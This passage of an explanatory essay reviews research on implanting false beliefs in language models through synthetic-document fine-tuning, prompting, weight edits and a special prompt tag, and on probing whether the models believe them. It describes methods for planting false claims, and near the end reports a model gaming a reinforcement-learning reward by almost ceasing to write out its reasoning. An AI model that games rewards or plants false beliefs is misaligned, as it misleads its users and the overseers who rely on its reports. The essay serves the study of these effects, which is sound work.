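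The cake claim counts as egregious. The researchers mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and gave it one claim at a time by one of three methods. For prompting, they had another model write 20 instructions that stated the claim as convincingly as possible, and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they changed a small set of weights so that a phrase such as "the best temperature for baking a cake" led to 450°F instead of 350°F. The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning.

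Direct editing, which handles one short sentence at a time, mostly failed. The edited models rarely connected the sentences into a consistent story or used them in other tasks. Comparing prompting with training is more informative.

### Acting and reasoning on the claim

The table matches the behavioural tests to the human tests they most resemble. The last two columns show the usual result for the more plausible claims.

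| Test | Example | Closest human test | Claim in the prompt | Claim trained in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | Write code for a smart oven | Guidance of action | Uses the claim | Uses the claim |
| Causal questions | Advise a commercial bakery on heat safety | Use in inference | Uses the claim | Uses the claim |
| Rough estimates | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment | Use in inference | Uses the claim | Uses the claim |
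| Debate | Answer a second model that argues against the claim | Evidence sensitivity | Often gives it up | Usually keeps it |
| Longer reasoning | Think for up to 30 steps before answering | Evidence sensitivity | Not tested | Usually keeps it |

The questions in the first three rows did not mention the claim. To estimate a maintenance budget, for example, a model has to work out that hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another false claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match the Fibonacci sequence, a pattern of numbers common in nature. When asked to estimate the income of university courses that combine psychology with finance, a model trained on this claim listed the imaginary discovery among the reasons universities had opened such courses. Trained models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

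These results show that training in a claim does more than make a model repeat a memorised sentence. But they are weak evidence of belief, because prompted models behaved similarly. Someone who only supposed that cakes bake at 450°F would also raise her estimate of what bakeries spend on ovens.

The effect of training in a false claim does not always spread to related statements. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used a truth probe to score the cake claim and 20 related statements that would be more likely if the claim were true. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, training raised the claim's score from 0.27 to 0.80 and the related statements' average score from 0.48 to 0.75. In a model with 8 billion weights, the claim's score rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the related statements' scores stayed about the same.

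### When someone challenges the claim

Prompted and trained models differed most when somebody questioned the claim. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, not its training. They then asked about the vote in Kansas. The trained model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52 per cent to 48. The prompted model said voters had rejected it, and replaced the invented name in its prompt, "Value the Unborn", with the real one, "Value Them Both".

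The prompted model evidently still had the correct information about the vote while it reasoned from the false claim. This resembles how a defence lawyer accepts, for the purposes of a trial, that her client is innocent. The instruction may have made the prompt an obvious thing to disregard, but prompted models also often dropped their claims in debate, where the second model only argued with them.

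To check whether trained models might just be pretending, Slocum and colleagues also told a model that had not been trained on a false claim to pretend that the claim was true. It gave the false answer to direct questions, but much less often when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then set up situations in which a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the pretending model usually stopped giving the false answer, much as a child pretending to eat a plastic biscuit does not swallow it. The trained models mostly kept giving the false answer, which is good evidence that they were not pretending in the same way.

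Training worked less well for blatantly false claims. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. In this respect, the claim was more like an assumption made to solve problems than a settled belief.

Extra reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues trained six claims into Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason in writing before it answers, and asked it to look for contradictions with other information it had learned. It rejected the trained-in claims in at most about 10 per cent of its reasoning. In one case it wrote that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. They suggest that models may not have learned to use extra reasoning to question what they already treat as true.

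Slocum and colleagues treat it as a sign of belief when a model keeps a claim under challenge. Sensitivity to evidence seems to require that the model give the claim up, but whether it should depends on what the challenger offers. In their published debate about Kansas, the second model argued that such a narrow vote could hardly have changed the law so quickly, but it never gave the real result. Someone who remembered the amendment passing would have had little reason to change her mind.

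The trained models did worse when the researchers pointed out known facts that contradicted a claim, usually keeping the claim and saying vaguely that the matter was complicated. They changed their answers much more often after an invented web search returned a full account of the truth. For most grades, invented search results led untrained models to accept false claims to a similar extent, so the trained claims were about as easy to overturn in this way as the models' ordinary knowledge. This fits Helton's requirement that a believer be able to revise a belief, although the search changed only the models' answers in that conversation, not their weights.

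The models learned the claims less like humans do. When the researchers rewrote the documents to name famous institutions, believable invented ones or none at all, the strength of the implanted claims hardly changed. Even young children pay more attention to how reliable a source is.

### Two kinds of probe

Slocum and colleagues first used a standard truth probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements. Whether the model had been prompted with a false claim or trained on it, the probe usually scored the claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. A prompted claim can therefore pass the probe even though the model stops asserting it when challenged. This is further evidence that a probe's score can reflect a premise the model has adopted only temporarily, as it did when a model played a spiritual guide.

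For the stricter probe, the researchers trained 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, with every statement correctly labelled as true or false, and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. Because some of the trained claims were true, the probe could not succeed just by detecting which topics the model had recently been trained on. Slocum and colleagues reason that if such a probe can still pick out a false claim, the activations may carry information about its falsity that is not apparent from the model's answers.

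The probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The three earlier misses are better evidence than the later ones, because the model's original training data contradicted those claims, whereas the model had never read what really happened in the later events.

To find out what the stricter probe was using, the researchers broke it down into "features", recurring patterns in the activations that often correspond to a recognisable subject or style. Of the 20 most important features, some responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as expected. Another responded to impossible "what if" questions, such as how much helium would lift an elephant, and made the probe more likely to classify a claim as false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may represent trained claims somewhat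 as it represents hypothetical scenarios.

If so, the model might partly treat a trained claim as a supposition. But the feature ranked only 14th, and its examples all concern strange physics, as do several of the egregious claims, including one that bees can break the sound barrier. The feature may therefore reflect what these claims are about rather than the model's attitude to them. Other features responded to whether something was normal or surprising, and the generated documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. As Slocum and colleagues point out, a probe can distinguish a trained claim from real knowledge without the model disbelieving the claim.

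### Documents labelled as false

People can read a novel without coming to believe its story, partly because they know it is fiction. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a similar label would keep a model from believing false claims in its training documents. They began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also identified the false parts in the warning.

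The warnings weakened the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When asked directly about such documents, the models easily recognised them as untrustworthy, but they seem not to have used this ability during training. Something similar may have happened to Gilbert's distracted readers, who were swayed by statements marked as false.

An instruction to pretend worked much better. The researchers trained a model on conversations that began with the false description and an instruction to answer as if it were true. When they later removed this opening, the model no longer gave the false answers. The same approach worked only partly with documents. A warning in the conversations, without any instruction to pretend, again protected the model only against egregious claims.

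This suggests that having a role in which to use a false claim can be enough to quarantine it and keep it out of the weights, whereas recognising the claim as false is not. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training changed the part of the model that handles role-play but not its ordinary answers. A simpler possibility is that the model had less to learn because it could find the answers in the false description at the start of the conversation. Training a model with the full description but no instruction to pretend would help separate these explanations.

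A label can also attribute a claim to someone's beliefs. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training Qwen3 on about 20,000 documents of the form "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". One claim was that lipoic acid does not help a certain enzyme work. A model that kept that attribution would learn something about Qwen3 without changing its view of lipoic acid.

The model learned what Qwen3 supposedly believed. It also asserted the false claim itself to a moderate degree, especially when its instructions said it was Qwen3, and less when they said it was Claude, another company's model. The name in the instructions should have made no difference if the model had simply lost the words "Qwen3 believes", so it was probably playing Qwen3 as the documents described it, at least in part. It adopted harmful claims much less. When the researchers put some of the documents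 in the context instead of training on them, the model did not adopt the claim at all.

### A tag for any claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning normally requires new training for each claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would treat any claim inside a special tag in its prompt as true. They trained it on examples in which a tagged claim was followed by a document that assumed it. Some of the claims were true, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The training data also included ordinary questions with an empty tag or no tag.

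The model, based on Qwen3-8B, was then tested on claims it had not been trained on. Its "belief rate" was the share of answers that followed the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as the source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, this rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000.

Part of this rise may come from the model no longer saying where it got the claim. In a related test, the original model followed 30 per cent of tagged claims, but followed only 8 per cent without citing the prompt. After training, a larger version with 27 billion weights followed about 90 per cent, but followed at most 20 per cent without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that the larger model was mostly following the tag.

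The smaller model was also easier to talk out of a claim than models trained on that claim alone. In one test of 80 claims, a user first said that reliable sources disagreed and then that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model kept the false claim through both rebuttals in 0.6 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the newly trained model. Training worked least well for egregious claims and events after the cutoff. Slocum and colleagues had found later events easy to implant, but this model, whose original training did not cover them, tended to attribute them to the prompt.

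Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief with a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they point towards. They counted words such as "false" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, among the top ten. When the original model finished reading a tagged claim, the average count was 0.53 for false claims and 0.01 for true ones. After training, it was about 0.01 for both.

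This suggests that the trained model did not mark the tagged claim as false. But training also lowered the reading for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. The model seems less likely to register falsehoods anywhere in its prompt, so a low reading is weaker evidence that it took a particular claim to be true.

The tag also makes these claims unlike most human beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger chose their training settings so that the model would return to its usual answers when the tag was absent. If the trained model is the believer, a claim that someone can switch on and off with a tag lacks setting independence. If each conversation is a separate believer, the claim could count as a belief that lasts as long as that believer exists.

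### Confusing the real with the invented

A model trained on documents that confidently describe things that do not exist may become worse at recognising other invented things. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking models whether things were real or fictional. The fictional things included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and new inventions, such as a mineral called orrenite. The researchers matched each fictional thing with a real one of the same type. The score was the average probability that the model gave to "real" for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones, so a score of 1 means perfect separation.

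| Fictional things | Original model | Models trained on one false claim | Model trained to follow the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fictions | 0.992 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| New inventions | 0.938 | 0.620 | 0.842 |

The models trained on one false claim still recognised real things. The separation between real and invented things fell because these models gave newly invented things an average probability of 34 per cent of being real, compared with about 1 per cent for the original model. The training documents had nothing to do with orrenite, so training on one falsehood had made these models more willing to accept others. The model trained to follow the tag kept more of the distinction, perhaps because it had learned to link false claims to the tag, or because its training included ordinary questions.

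*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports a similar effect on simple statements, such as "Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*". In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, a truth probe scored true statements 0.88 higher on average than false ones. Training on the cake claim reduced this gap to 0.78, and training on the claim that arithmetic varies from place to place reduced it to 0.67. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left it almost unchanged. But training on correct mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content is not the only possible cause of the reduction.

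### Belief or stubbornness?

A model that keeps defending a claim when challenged may only have learned to resist correction. One conversation published by Sutradhar and Roger seems to be an example. The model had a false claim about the founding of Netflix in its tag. A user told it twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim. Both times it replied that the claim was accurate and that the sources supported it, without asking what they contained. Models trained on bad medical advice likewise defended false claims on every subject tested.

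Stubbornness does not easily explain all of Slocum and colleagues' results. They used the same method for all 24 claims, so if it had simply made models stubborn, the models should have kept the false law of gravity as firmly as the false result in Kansas. The models also changed their answers in response to search results. A more direct test would be to put an unrelated falsehood into a trained model's earlier reply and see whether the model defended that too.

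A further problem with Sutradhar and Roger's study is that they then trained their model against their own measure. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and rewarded answers that followed the claim without naming the prompt as the source. This raised the share of claims that survived both rebuttals from 47 to 55 per cent. But they acknowledge that a model could earn the reward by learning not to mention the tag, without believing the claim any more than before. In one early attempt, the belief rate reached 1.0 because the model had almost stopped writing out its reasoning, which left little text where it could mention the prompt.

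Nobody rewarded the model for its lens readings, so they are a more independent check. After reinforcement learning, the model was less likely to keep a claim through the two rebuttals if the claim's readings contained more falsity words (correlation −0.37). A model that defended everything equally would not show this pattern. Before reinforcement learning, the model already kept nearly half of its claims, but the correlation was close to zero (0.03).
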